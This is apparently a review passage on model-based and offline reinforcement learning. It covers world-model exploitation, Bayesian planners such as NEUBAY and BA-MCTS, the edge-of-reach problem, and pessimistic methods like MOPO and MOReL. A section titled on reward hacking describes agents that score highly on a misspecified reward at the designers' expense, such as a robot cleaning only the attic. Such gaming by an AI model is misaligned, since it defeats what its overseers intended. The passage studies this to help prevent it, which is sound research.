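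The safe horizon fits an older finding by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They generated 1,000 random decision problems with 10 states and 2 actions each, estimated a model of each from 5 to 50 short recordings, and planned with various discount factors. The true discount factor was 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, but the discount factor that produced the best plans averaged less than 0.65, a horizon of under three steps. It rose as the data increased. Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. With a very short horizon, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can rank first, whereas with a long horizon, errors in the model can make many more policies rank first.

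A shorter planning horizon can also lower the return, because the planner ignores later rewards that still count. Jiang and colleagues' bound allows a loss of up to 90 points, even with a perfect model, when a planner looks 11 steps ahead in a task with an effective horizon of 101. The safe horizon doesn't remove this loss, since it describes the task itself and not just how far the planner looks. Jiang and colleagues' planner also treated its estimated model as true. A Bayesian planner with the right posterior already maximises the average real return, so it can't expect to gain by looking less far ahead. Many planners still use short horizons. The one in *HaM-World* (2026) looks 6 steps ahead and replans from a real observation after every step, but NEUBAY, which keeps one model for a whole rollout, uses much longer horizons.

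### The link to reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent does well by the reward function it was given but badly by the one its designers wanted. Skalse and colleagues define it as the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions instead of two models. In their example, the owner of a house values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards a robot only for the attic. That reward ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the owner would prefer to have the two rooms cleaned.

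*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Suppose the model ranks a worse policy above a better one. We can define a new reward function that scores each action in each situation by how much more often the worse policy really takes it than the better policy does. This reward ranks the worse policy higher in the real world, with no model error, so the agent's mistake about what would happen becomes a mistake about what to value. However, the new reward reproduces only that one reversal and may rank other policies quite differently from the model.

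An error in the world model can't always reproduce the effect of an error in the reward. Suppose the true reward is given for pressing a green button and a mistaken one is given for pressing a red button, whatever else happens. The two rewards rank "always green" and "always red" in opposite orders. No error about the consequences of pressing could cause this reversal, because the return depends only on which button the agent presses. The paper's main theorem covers both kinds of reversal and includes Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result as a special case.

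### From a misranked pair to a bad choice

The theorem shows that misranked pairs exist, but a planner may never choose the worse plan in one. In the coin-toss example, the model misranks plan B and the gamble, but the planner picks plan A, which is the best, so it loses nothing. Skalse and colleagues write of their own definition that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They add that a misranking matters less if the search is unlikely to find it. A robot learning to wash dishes won't discover a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank that behaviour too low.

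Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the standard of no reversals too strict to be useful. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the mistaken reward tracks the true one, and count optimisation as reward hacking only if its true result is worse than the base policy's. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests this approach as a refinement. If random play were the base policy in the Doom experiment, the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures would narrowly count as exploiting the model, because they did slightly worse than random play in the real game.

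The simulation lemma also limits how much the planner can lose. Lobel and Parr show that the policy the model rates highest falls short of the best policy by at most 2B. This limit holds for any number of policies, so stronger search can't push the loss past it. With an effective horizon of 11 and a largest error δ of 0.0001, the limit is about 0.02 points out of a possible 11. However, δ is the error in the worst situation, and a learned model may be almost entirely wrong about situations missing from its data. In that case the bound allows nearly any loss.

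A less demanding bound comes from Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*. If e(π) = J(π) − Ĵ(π) is the model's error on a policy, then

J(best) − J(chosen) ≤ e(best) − e(chosen)

When a planner uses a model to compare two policies, any error that the policies share cancels out. Ariq and Ahmad tested this with 45 policies for each of two simulated robots, one running and one walking, using rollouts of 500 steps. The model ordered about 98% of the pairs correctly for the runner and 90% for the walker. When they chose the top-rated policy from groups of 32 instead of 8, the average normalised loss fell for the runner but rose from 0.047 to 0.083 for the walker.

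Those policies had all learned in the real environment (here, a standard simulator), so they had not been selected for exploiting the model's errors. Ariq and Ahmad then continued training ten policies per task using only the model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points for the runner and 29 for the walker. Predicted returns also fell, though by less, whereas in the usual pattern the search inflates them. In one case, the real return dropped from 329 to 150 while the predicted return barely changed, going from 372 to 373.

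Results are similarly mixed for models that generate video of a robot's actions. In *WorldGym* (2025), a model greatly overestimated the success of a robot policy with random noise added to its actions, but still ranked the less noisy versions higher. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two models on eight robot policies. One ordered all eight exactly as the reference simulator did. The other underestimated the three strongest, whose real success rates were 79%, 82% and 85%, by 12, 13 and 18 percentage points, so it rated the best one lowest of the three. Someone choosing among those three by predicted success would have picked the 82% policy, whose real success rate is 3 percentage points below the best one's.

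The theorem also doesn't cover the Bayesian planner at the centre of the dispute. It compares two fixed models with finitely many states, whereas a Bayesian planner averages over many models and expects its beliefs to change as it acts. If those beliefs are part of the state, there are infinitely many states, a case the paper leaves to future work. The coin-toss argument still applies, because under any mixture of models the gamble is worth the average of its two outcomes. A Bayesian planner will therefore also have misranked pairs, unless its ranking is perfect.

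Averaging over models changes how the planner handles the example with the risky action. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that the first action is the safe one. With an effective horizon of 101, the planner values the first action at 80.8 points and the second at 70.7, so it chooses the first. If its probabilities are right, it gets 80.8 on average, as predicted. But in four cases out of ten it chooses the risky action and gets 50.5 instead of 101. More search wouldn't help, because the planner has already compared the actions correctly given what it knows. It would need more evidence about which one is safe, and a 1% risk typically takes about a hundred tries to show up.

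## Bayesian planners in experiments

A planner that can't yet tell a safe action from a risky one may learn more as it acts, and a full Bayesian planner allows for this before it starts. It treats its own belief as part of the state. The state then has two parts: the situation in the world, s, and the belief, b, which gives a probability to each model. When the agent takes action a and observes a reward r and a new situation s′, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

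b′(m) ∝ b(m) · P(s′, r | s, a, m)

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Probability shifts toward the models that made the outcome look likely. To look ahead, the planner imagines an outcome, updates its belief as if the outcome were real, and continues from there. Researchers call this a Bayes-adaptive decision problem.

Suppose an agent has 100 plays on two slot machines. The first pays 1 point half the time. The second pays 1 point either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Each machine is worth half a point per play on average, so a planner that ignored learning would value them equally. But if the agent tries the second machine once and wins, the probability that it is the 90% kind rises from 50% to 90%, and its expected payout becomes 0.82 points per play. If the agent loses, it can switch to the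 first machine. This strategy earns about 66 points on average, against 50 for playing only the first machine. A planner that penalized the second machine for being uncertain would never try it, and so would never learn which kind it is.

The agent doesn't have to store these probabilities. Its belief depends only on its prior and what it has seen, so a policy that uses the whole history can do just as well.

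### An ensemble in place of the posterior

In practice, a planner can treat each model in an ensemble as a sample from the posterior. This approach became established with PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials*. PETS trains several neural networks on the same data. Before each action, it generates candidate sequences of actions, simulates each sequence in different networks, and averages the returns. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and searches again. PETS averages over models, as a Bayesian planner should, but because it compares fixed sequences of actions, it doesn't count what the agent might learn from an action as part of that action's value.

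A rollout can keep one member of the ensemble to the end or draw a new one at each step, and this choice strongly affects the range of predicted outcomes. Suppose half the models predict that a robot moves 9 cm per step and the other half predict 11 cm. A rollout that keeps one model for 100 steps ends at 900 cm or 1,100 cm. A rollout that draws a new model at every step ends near 1,000 cm, typically within about 10 cm. If one of the two groups is right, the robot will end up at 900 or 1,100 cm, but the planner that switches models assigns almost no probability to either outcome.

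Switching models during a rollout does no harm if the planner updates its belief after each imagined step. Once it has imagined a step of 11 cm, Bayes' rule puts all the probability on the models that predict 11 cm, so the planner draws only from those afterwards. Keeping one model for the whole rollout has the same effect without the updates. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of past data, commonly do neither. They pick a model at random for each prediction, and every model is equally likely to be picked regardless of the earlier steps in the rollout.

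### An option the data never covered

NEUBAY, which uses one model per rollout and applies no penalty for uncertainty, is the most direct test so far of a Bayesian planner on realistic tasks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* introduces the idea with a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines like those above. The first arm pays out half the time. The training data are 1,000 plays of the first arm, so they contain no information about the second.

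The members of an ensemble trained on these data make similar predictions for the first arm but differ on the second, where the estimated uncertainty is about ten times as large. The experiment compares agents that subtract a penalty proportional to this uncertainty with a Bayesian agent that has no penalty. With a large enough penalty, an agent plays the first arm every time. The Bayesian agent tries the unseen arm briefly and then settles on whichever seems better. The unseen arm's chance of a reward ranged from 1% to 99% across tests of 100 plays each. The Bayesian agent did much better than the penalised one when the unseen arm was good, and slightly worse when it was the worse arm, because it used a few plays to find that out.

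This setting favours a Bayesian agent, since a bad play loses at most one point and the agent has plenty of time to recover. The ensemble's predictions about the second arm are also not based on data. They come from the networks' random starting weights and the way the networks extrapolate, which here happened to produce a usefully wide range of predictions.

The NEUBAY paper also proves, by constructing a case, that a Bayesian planner can beat one that prepares for the worst model in a set. The margin in that case grows as the data become less informative about the worst-case planner's policy. The proof requires the posterior to give the true model some probability, so it doesn't cover misspecification.

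### NEUBAY on 33 datasets

For simulated robots, NEUBAY trains 128 networks on the recorded data and keeps the 100 that best predict data held back from training. Each rollout starts from a point partway through a real recording, and the policy then acts inside one of these networks. The policy has a memory that covers the whole episode, up to 1,000 steps, so it can adapt to whichever network it is acting in and, at test time, to the real environment.

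The rollout stops when the ensemble's predictions for a step differ from one another more than they do for any step in the recorded data, or when the episode ends. Most earlier methods stop after 1 to 20 steps. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, NEUBAY's 75th-percentile rollout lasted between 64 and 512 steps. Layer normalisation, a standard technique that limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, helped make these long rollouts possible. In one set of tests without it, the predictions diverged after about 10 steps.

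The table compares NEUBAY with the best rival that uses a world model and some form of pessimism. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert policy, though scores can exceed 100 because the experts aren't perfect.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (walking, running, hopping) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (the same robots, narrower data) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
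| Adroit (a robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The NEUBAY paper calls these results competitive, which is fair for the first row but not for the last. Comparing one method with the best of many is a hard test, and on D4RL locomotion NEUBAY has the fifth-highest average among the 15 methods with an average. On Adroit, ReBRAC, which uses no world model, averaged 35.2, higher than any of the planners.

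The paper reports seven new records for NEUBAY on individual datasets, three of them statistically significant. The count seems generous because it includes a pen-spinning task on which NEUBAY scored 91.3 and ReBRAC, which has no world model, scored 102.8. The best rival with a world model scored 74.1 on that task.

NEUBAY's results depended on the data. It was among the best methods on five of the eleven datasets that came from poor behaviour, such as random movements. It was also among the best on five of the seven that came from better behaviour with a fair amount of variety, such as the full training history of a policy that improved over time. But it was among the best on only three of the other fifteen, where the behaviour was decent but covered a narrow range of situations. It scored 54.2 on recordings of a moderately skilled hopping robot, where the best method scored 110.8, and close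 to zero in the two largest mazes, where the best method scored about 60.

An agent most needs to know the limits of its model when its data are narrow. A planner with the right posterior can still do worse than a pessimistic one in a particular world, as the Bayesian agent did when the unseen arm was bad. But it shouldn't regularly do worse across many worlds of the kind its prior describes. The paper suggests that current ensembles may approximate the posterior poorly when data are narrow. It also attributes the poor results in the mazes to the difficulty of modelling a robot that keeps bumping into things, and to rewards so rare that the agent seldom finds one.

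### Failures with a perfect model

A low score doesn't always mean that the planner exploited its world model. Most offline methods keep rollouts short so that the model's errors don't build up, and they need some way to judge what happens after a rollout ends. They train another network to estimate the value of each action, which is the return the agent can expect from then on. Training moves each estimate toward the reward for the current step plus the discounted estimate for the next one:

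Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and a′ is the action the policy would take next. Some situations can only come up at the last step of a rollout. Their values appear on the right-hand side of this rule but never on the left, so training uses them without correcting them. If the network overestimates the value of one of these situations, the error spreads back to the steps that lead there, and the policy learns to head for it.

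Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem and exposed it by replacing the learned world model in the standard offline procedure with the real simulator, changing nothing else. If model errors were the only problem, the scores should have risen, but on five of nine datasets they fell from above 87 to below 20. On one hopping dataset the score dropped from 112.6 to 6.1. The results for a running robot changed much less, and on one dataset its score rose slightly. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in existing methods all become zero, and methods that differ only in their penalties become identical.

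A small example confirmed the cause. The agent moved around a flat surface in a task that lasts 30 steps, with 10-step rollouts that started from a central square. Performance improved at first, but then the estimated values grew without limit. Under its final policy, the agent ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary place at the edge of its reach. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values only at the edge-of-reach situations, which were 0.4% of the situations that came up in training, the agent learned the task.

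They also checked whether model errors could explain the runaway values seen with learned models on the standard benchmark. Those values passed 10 billion, so with an effective horizon of 100 steps, the model would have had to predict rewards of around 100 million per step. The rewards in the rollouts were between about 2 and 5 per step, no higher than the real ones.

Their remedy, RAVL, trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. The networks tend to disagree about situations whose values never get corrected, so this mostly lowers the estimates for those situations. With the perfect model, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets. Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties for model uncertainty had mainly been fixing the edge-of-reach problem by accident, because model errors and the edge-of-reach problem both get worse farther from the data. The correlation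 between one such penalty and the disagreement of RAVL's value networks was modest, from 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, so the test with the perfect model is stronger evidence. Sims and colleagues also say that learned models on these benchmarks are unusually accurate, and that model errors may matter more elsewhere. On tasks where the agent sees only images, they kept a penalty for model uncertainty because it improved the results.

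Under either definition of model exploitation, an agent with a perfect world model can't exploit it. But a value network is also a learned predictor, and in this experiment the search for a better policy found the network's errors and made them worse. A better posterior over world models wouldn't have helped, because the agent's model was already perfect. An exact Bayesian planner wouldn't have this problem, since it would compute values to the end of the task instead of estimating them, but any planner that uses learned estimates for part of the calculation might.

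### Changing NEUBAY's parts

NEUBAY uses long rollouts because of the edge-of-reach problem. The value estimate at the end of an H-step rollout is multiplied by γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 95% after 5 steps, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. A long rollout therefore relies more on the world model's predicted rewards and less on the value network. Janner and colleagues had found that single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit of a model, but their agent, unlike an offline one, kept collecting real data that could correct bad value estimates.

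The NEUBAY paper tested the design by changing one part at a time. The table shows the average scores on the two locomotion benchmarks.

| Change | D4RL (12 datasets) | NeoRL (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 20 models instead of 100 | 71.6 | 60.3 |
| 5 models instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| Rollouts stop at the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| Rollouts stop at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |
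| Small penalty for uncertainty (0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| Large penalty (5.0) | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Policy without memory | 75.8 | 66.8 |

Rollout length made the biggest difference. Stopping at the 90th percentile shortened rollouts to roughly 1 to 10 steps, about the length earlier methods used. The value estimates then rose far above the returns the agent earned. In this case, the agent did worse when it used its world model less.

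Ensemble size also mattered, which supports the view that a better approximation to the posterior leads to better plans. The paper thinks 100 models is close to the practical limit of what ensembles can offer on these tasks, and adding more wouldn't remove errors that all the members share. The experiments used settings chosen for the full version of NEUBAY, so the altered versions might have scored higher with settings of their own. (The policy without memory did get some retuning.)

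Removing the policy's memory lowered NEUBAY's scores only a little on D4RL and slightly improved the average on NeoRL. An agent without memory can't work out which model it is in, so most of NEUBAY's success with these robots doesn't come from learning during the test. But in the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, removing memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

No penalty strength raised the average score much, but penalties had large effects on particular datasets. Penalties raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 with the moderately skilled hopping robot, and from 24.5 to 48.2 on random recordings of the same robot. In the mazes, every penalty tried lowered the average from 43.2 to 12 or less. The datasets that benefited needed penalties of different strengths, and the paper gives no way to tell in advance which strength a dataset needs.

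Of these experiments, the hopping robot looks most like a case of a Bayesian planner exploiting its model. An agent with the right posterior can't expect to gain from a penalty, because it already maximises its average return. Risky plans might have done worse on the real robot than in the average model of a good posterior, so that the penalty happened to help. But the penalty nearly doubled the score, so it seems more likely that the ensemble overestimated how well some plans would do or that the value estimates were too high. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

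### How much caution NEUBAY contains

NEUBAY stops a rollout where its models disagree too much, but it applies no penalty when it does. It uses the value network to estimate what would have followed, so a plan that leads into unfamiliar territory can still get a high rating. MOReL, an earlier method that also reacts when disagreement passes a threshold, is more pessimistic. It treats the agent as having fallen into a state with a large penalty and no exit, which effectively forbids the plan.

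Stopping the rollout still departs from the Bayesian ideal. A planner that fully trusted its posterior would continue every rollout to the end and average the results, however much the models disagreed. NEUBAY instead stops a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. This makes it cautious about using the models without making it pessimistic about the plan. The agent therefore can't search through long imagined futures where the models are unreliable, which is how the controller in the Doom experiment found its exploits.

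ADM-v2 offers some evidence that the limit on rollout length matters. This method simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and penalizes uncertainty. According to the NEUBAY paper, ADM-v2's results show that very long rollouts help most when the penalty is strong and can hurt when it is light. An agent with neither a penalty nor a rollout limit would be a cleaner test of the Bayesian view, but the table above doesn't include one.

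Other parts of NEUBAY make the agent more cautious. On most locomotion datasets, real recordings get at least half the weight in training, which the paper describes as a soft way to limit trust in the model. The part of the network that handles memory learns very slowly, which helps keep value estimates from growing out of control. The value networks learn from the lower of two estimates, which may make their own estimates slightly too low. The paper doesn't count these measures as "explicit conservatism", a term it reserves for pessimism that designers add on purpose.

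NEUBAY's designers also used the real environment to choose its settings. For each dataset, they tried several learning rates for the memory and several proportions of real data, up to 15 combinations on D4RL locomotion, and reported the combination that scored best in the real environment. This is common practice, and the rival methods were tuned the same way, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair. But an agent with only recorded data couldn't choose its settings this way. A setting that led the agent to exploit errors in its model would have scored poorly in the real environment, and the designers would have dropped it. They suggest choosing settings by their performance under the learned posterior instead, which would remove this outside check.

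### Tree search with beliefs

Chen and colleagues solve the Bayes-adaptive problem more directly. Their method, BA-MCTS, keeps a probability for each model in an ensemble and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero used to play chess and Go. Each simulation starts from the current situation and probabilities. At each step, it picks an action, draws the next situation from the models in proportion to their probabilities, and updates those probabilities. Robots have infinitely many possible actions and outcomes, so the search starts with a few and adds more as it returns to the same branch. When a simulation reaches a situation the search hasn't visited, or its depth limit, a value network estimates the remaining reward. The agent then trains a policy on the results, so it doesn't need to search when it acts in the real environment.

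An earlier planner, BAMCP, drew one model at the start of each simulation and used it until the end, as NEUBAY does. Chen and colleagues couldn't do this because their search adds outcomes gradually, which changes how often it visits each one. Drawing a single model is then no longer equivalent to updating the belief.

To test whether belief updates improve predictions, they replayed imagined actions in the real simulator. With updates, the predictions were more accurate on 10 of 12 datasets than when every model kept the same weight. The difference was often tiny, but on one hopping dataset the overall error fell from 201.5 to 37.6.

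The method still includes pessimism, subtracting at each step a penalty proportional to how much the models disagree about the value of what comes next. Chen and colleagues explain that updating beliefs helps the agent follow the better members of the ensemble, but that in some regions no member may be any good. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the search's estimate converges to the best achievable value in the penalised model as the number of simulations grows, apart from an error due to the value network. The theorem doesn't establish how well the resulting plan will work in reality.

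On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, BA-MCTS averaged 80.3. MOBILE, a strong pessimistic method, averaged 76.5 when Chen and colleagues ran it, but the NEUBAY paper lists it at 80.0, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. BA-MCTS also did well at controlling plasma in a simulated fusion reactor. The test environment was a neural network trained on recordings from a real reactor, so a plan that exploited that network's errors would have scored well too.

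To measure what each part contributes, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the method on the code of an older one that scored 65.2 and didn't update its beliefs. They then ran it with and without tree search, and with and without the penalty:

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Belief updates only | 71.1 | 55.4 |
| Belief updates and tree search | 74.5 | 60.6 |

Removing the penalty lowered scores by about 14 points with tree search and 16 without it. Tree search raised the average score in the right-hand column by 5 points, whereas it should have lowered the scores there if stronger search made exploitation worse. Nearly all of that rise comes from one walking dataset, on which results without search varied enormously from run to run. On the other eleven datasets, search made almost no difference on average. This is weak evidence against the idea that more search always increases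 exploitation, though the search here considered only about 10 to 20 candidate actions at a time.

Chen and colleagues say that the penalty stops the agent from exploiting errors in its models. They may be right, but they also keep the imagined segments of experience short, which causes the edge-of-reach problem. Some of the 14 points could come from the penalty incidentally holding down value estimates. Running the same versions with a perfect model, as Sims and colleagues did, would help show how many.

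Results on individual datasets also suggest that the effect of a penalty depends on the rest of the method. On recordings of the running robot from a mixture of medium and expert policies, removing the penalty from BA-MCTS cut its score from 76.2 to 26.6, while NEUBAY scored 109.5 without a penalty. On recordings of the moderately skilled hopping robot, adding a penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score, but removing the penalty from BA-MCTS raised its score from 96.7 to 104.4.

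## Avoiding uncertain plans and testing them in reality

Penalizing uncertainty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on one dataset but ruined its score in the mazes, so benchmark scores alone can't justify pessimism. Pessimism is attractive mainly because it aims to guarantee that a plan will do at least as well as predicted, whereas a Bayesian planner with the right beliefs does as well as it expects only on average.

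### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, presented a method that plans with an altered reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model may be about the result of taking action a in situation s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The reasoning starts from how a model comes to overrate a policy. If the model knows the rewards, it can only do so by predicting, at some steps of the rollout, a next situation that is better than the real one would be. The total overestimate is the discounted sum of these differences in value. If no reward is larger than R in size, no situation can be worth more than R/(1 − γ), which limits the damage from any single wrong prediction. Yu and colleagues therefore set λ to γR/(1 − γ). If u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, the penalties add up to at least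 the total overestimate, and the penalised return J̃ is a floor under the real one:

J(π) ≥ J̃(π) for every policy π

Because the floor holds for every policy, a stronger search can only find a higher floor. The policy π̂ with the highest floor also satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · ε(π) for every policy π

where ε(π) is the discounted uncertainty that π meets in its imagined rollouts. One λε(π) covers the amount by which the model may underrate π, and the other is the penalty itself. The behaviour that produced the data should meet little uncertainty, so the planner should do about as well as that behaviour, or better.

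All of this requires u to bound the model's error in every situation, including those missing from the data. Yu and colleagues had no way to compute such a bound, so they used the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts, which they say "lacks theoretical guarantees". They intended it to capture both kinds of uncertainty, but it leaves out disagreement between the networks, the usual sign that data are lacking. Yu and colleagues also tuned λ by hand. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ would be 99 under the theory, so a possible error of 0.01 would cancel nearly all the reward from a step.

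On 12 locomotion datasets, MOPO scored about 37 on average, while the method it was built on, which has no penalty, scored 24. MOPO did better on 11 of them, but on one hopping dataset it scored 23.7 and the earlier method scored 56.0. Some of the average gain may have come from keeping value estimates from growing out of control, as Sims and colleagues' test with a perfect model suggests.

The pessimistic planner outperformed the data it learned from in two tests. Yu and colleagues gave it recordings of a simulated cheetah running and rewarded it for jumping. MOPO scored 4,017, the version without a penalty scored 2,971, and the best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the same reward. In the other test, a four-legged robot had to run 30 degrees off its usual direction. MOPO scored 2,531, the best recording scored 2,312, and the planner without a penalty scored 14.

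### Forbidding uncertain steps

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) divide all pairs of situations and actions into known and unknown. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model assigns at most a share α of its probability to the wrong next situations. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

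If κ equals the largest possible reward R and the model knows where the agent starts, the return in this altered world satisfies

J_HALT(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γRα / (1 − γ)²

The predicted return can therefore exceed the real one only by an amount that shrinks with α. The price depends on T, the number of steps before the best policy would first do something unknown. Even with α at zero and a perfect search, the planner may fall short of the best policy by up to

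2R / (1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

The factor in front of the expectation is the full range of possible returns. With γ = 0.99, the planner could lose up to 90% of that range if the best policy enters an unknown region after 10 steps, but only 5% if it does so after 300. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from recorded data can do much better.

In practice, MOReL treats a state-action pair as unknown when the predictions of any two of its four networks differ by more than a chosen threshold. In tests on four simulated robots, a planner without this safeguard often learned a decent policy at first, but on three of the robots its real performance could drop sharply after a few hundred rounds of improvement. MOReL's performance rose almost steadily, and its predicted return never substantially exceeded the real one. This is good evidence that more optimisation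 can make an unguarded planner worse, and that a rough detector of uncertainty can prevent this on tasks of this kind.

However, the detector can't supply missing knowledge. MOReL's hopping robot scored 3,642 with recordings from a partly trained policy, but only 2,354 with the same amount of data from random behaviour. This change in data also lowered the four-legged robot's score from 3,663 to 1,001.

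Yu and colleagues suggest that a graded penalty has an advantage over HALT because it lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground. But on the 12 benchmark datasets that both papers used, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. The methods also differ in other ways, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that designers can combine them.

A method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses an absorbing state like HALT, but with a reward of zero. That deters an agent only if it could otherwise expect a positive reward. In a task where every step has a negative reward, the agent would have an incentive to end the rollout.

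### Whether theory favours pessimism

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) argues that it is. The analysis is easiest to follow for a choice between slot machines. Ariq and Ahmad's bound applies here too, so a planner that picks the machine with the highest estimate loses at most e(best) − e(chosen), where e is a machine's real value minus its estimated value. The second term can make this bound large because the machine with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. This is the optimizer's curse, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation.

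Now suppose the planner subtracts from each estimate a margin Γ that is at least as large as the estimate's error. Then none of the reduced estimates is too high, so e(chosen) can't be negative and the second term can't add to the loss. The first term is at most 2Γ(best). The loss depends only on how well the data cover the best machine, so poor data about bad machines do no harm. Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps. They prove that when rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

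Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that this doesn't make pessimism the only justified rule. They study planners that score each machine by

average payout + α / √(number of recorded plays)

and pick the highest score. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is neutral and a positive α is optimistic. Suppose one machine averaged 0.6 over 100 plays and another averaged 0.7 over 4 plays. With α = −1, the scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the planner picks the first machine. With α at 0 or 1, it picks the second.

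Xiao and colleagues prove that, within limits on the size of α, all these rules have nearly the best possible worst-case performance. Which rule does better depends on the data. If the recordings cover some good machines and no bad ones, the pessimistic rule picks a good machine, while the optimistic rule may pick a bad one that the recordings don't cover. If the recordings cover only bad machines, the pessimistic rule stays with one of those and the optimistic rule finds a good one. Any rule that is optimal in one environment does arbitrarily worse than the best rule in some other environment.

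The two results are compatible. Jin and colleagues' guarantee is strong when the data cover the best option well, while Xiao and colleagues' worst case includes problems in which the best option has the fewest recorded plays. Pessimism therefore suits data from someone competent, whose records are likely to include good choices.

Xiao and colleagues also give a reason to favour pessimism when nobody knows how good the data are. The pessimist needs records of just one good machine, while the optimist needs records of nearly all the bad ones. If the well-covered machines are a random subset of 100, the pessimist has the smaller bound on its loss at least 99% of the time. With two machines, this guarantee falls to 50%. Xiao and colleagues also show that pessimism is optimal when each loss is measured against how hard it is to predict the best achievable value, though this standard is lenient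 in the cases where pessimism does badly.

The case for averaging still holds when the posterior is right. Pessimism makes sense for a designer who doesn't trust the prior, or who cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than about doing well on average.

Avoiding uncertain plans can also reduce performance in practice. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) added a small penalty for disagreement among the value networks of a trained planner called TD-MPC2. The planner's average score on eight tasks with a simulated humanoid fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the drop came from a task in which the humanoid reaches for a point with its left hand, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. TD-MPC2 had trained without the penalty, which may have made the change more disruptive. Another planner, BMPC, improved from 489 to 778 on a balancing task with the same penalty.

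### Learning from plans that fail

The guarantees so far apply to an agent that can only use existing data. An agent that can act can also correct its model by trying its plan and learning from the result. Suppose a walking robot's data include only short strides, and its model wrongly predicts that long ones are faster and just as stable. The planner chooses long strides and the robot falls, which provides the missing data about long strides. Trying the plan that looked best exposed the error, so no one had to know in advance where it was.

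Janner and colleagues built their method, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), around this cycle. The agent acts in the real environment, adds the results to its data and retrains the model. It then uses the model to run many short rollouts from situations in the data, improves its policy using the real and imagined experience, and acts again. Short rollouts limit how far the policy can drift from reality before the next correction. They also limit how far ahead the agent can plan with the model, which Frauenknecht and colleagues warn can lead to short-sighted decisions.

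The Infoprop method allows longer rollouts by tracking how much information is lost along the way. Rollouts that switch networks at every step mix uncertainty about the system with the randomness the networks predict. In a test on a simple random walk, such rollouts greatly overestimated how random the system was. Infoprop treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of the same real outcome and combines them into a single estimate. It ends a rollout when one step is too uncertain or when the total information lost passes a limit. As the agent collects data, it can use the model over a larger area.

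Frauenknecht and colleagues tested this on the Mini Wheelbot, a self-balancing unicycle robot that learned to race. The robot sent its data to a laptop, a computing cluster trained the policy inside the updated model, and the new policy went back to the robot to collect more data. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model. This shows the cycle can work on a fast, unstable machine outside a simulator. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of handling uncertainty carefully from the effect of repeated real trials.

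Some planners also revise their plans as they act. Dream-MPC takes a few action sequences from a learned policy and adjusts each one to raise its predicted return. Like PETS, it carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again, so an error in the model has little time to build up.

Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and real returns on a task in which the planner has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the differences were small, even though this version of the planner had no penalty for uncertainty. Spieler and Behnke think this was probably because the rollouts were short, and that replanning may also have helped.

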